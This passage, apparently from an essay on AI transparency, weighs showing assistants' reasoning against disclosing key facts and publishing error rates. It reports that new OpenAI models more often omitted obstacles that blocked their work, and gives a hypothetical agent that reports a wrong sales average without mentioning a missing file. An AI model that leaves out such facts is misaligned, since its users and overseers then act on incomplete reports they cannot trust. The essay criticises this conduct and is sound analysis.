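Kilpatrick observed that very few people read Gemini's reasoning. This is a serious objection to offering reasons on request, because most people won't ask, just as most of Kim and colleagues' participants never clicked a link to a source. Anything that could change a user's decision therefore belongs in the answer itself.

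The fact that few users read an assistant's reasoning is a poor argument for withholding it. Suppose 10,000 users get an answer with the same flaw in its reasoning, one in 1,000 opens the reasoning, and half of those readers notice the flaw. On average, five people will find it, and the chance that nobody does is less than 1%. If they can report it, those few readers can protect the other users. This works only for flaws that recur, and it works less well if users see a summary that omits the flaw.

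Reasons also take attention. A user who has to read a paragraph of them before every answer will soon stop reading them, and may then miss the warning about the water tablet. A closed panel avoids most of this problem, but Fernandes and colleagues did not include one in their experiment, so its effect on users' judgement is unknown.

The objection that bare answers hide errors is harder to answer, because a user who sees only "yes, you can" has nothing to check. But a fluent explanation can make an error more convincing. Kim and colleagues found that explanations had this effect, while links to sources made people more careful. The objection therefore supports giving conditions, calculations and sources, which the user can check, much more than it supports adding a paragraph of prose to every answer.

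### Leaving out reasons and leaving out facts

Some omissions are never defensible, even in a short answer, such as failing to mention an obstacle that blocked the work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, although they scored about the same on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

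Suppose a manager asks an agent for last year's average monthly sales, and the file for June is missing. Sales averaged $100,000 in the other eleven months and were $220,000 in June, so the agent reports $100,000 when the true average is $110,000. The manager needs to know that a file was missing, but not how the agent added up the rest. The test is whether she would act differently if she knew. If she would, the fact belongs in even a brief answer. The water tablet and the assistant's ignorance of the interviews also pass this test.

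Showing the trace would be a poor remedy for such omissions, because the manager might never open the pages of reasoning that mention the missing file, and the reasoning might not mention it at all. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the problem. A company can therefore have its models report what went wrong while keeping their answers short and their traces hidden. But a written principle isn't enough on its own, since these models left things out even though OpenAI had added a section on being clear about limits to the *Model Spec* three months before releasing them.

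### Publishing error rates

Users could also learn how far to trust a bare answer if companies published how often their models are wrong on particular tasks. Someone with a question about medicines could use the error rate to decide whether to call a pharmacist. Suppose the call takes $10 worth of her time, and following a wrong answer does $1,000 of harm on average. She should call if the assistant is wrong more than 1% of the time. At an error rate of 3%, the call prevents $30 of expected harm, and at 0.3% only $3.

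Measuring such a rate isn't difficult where experts agree on the answers. If an assistant made three mistakes on 1,000 representative questions, its error rate would almost certainly be below 1%, because an assistant with a rate of 1% would do that well in only about one in 100 such tests. The company would have to repeat the test for each new version. Users would have more reason to believe an independent tester than the company, because the tester would have no interest in choosing easy questions.

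*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests OpenAI has published of how well its models follow the *Model Spec*. The *Model Spec* covers honesty and factuality, among much else, so a good score is reassuring. But the score measures whether a model behaves as OpenAI intends, and a model can follow every rule and still be wrong about a drug.

An error rate lets users base their trust in the assistant on how reliable it is, which Anthropic's constitution calls for, without revealing any reasoning that a rival could copy. But it can't replace the facts that belong in the answer. If the assistant told everyone that the painkiller was safe, it would be right for 95% of the people who asked but wrong for everyone who took a water tablet.

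Some advice may never have a reliable error rate. If the manager hires Ann and she does well, nobody finds out whether Ben would have done better.
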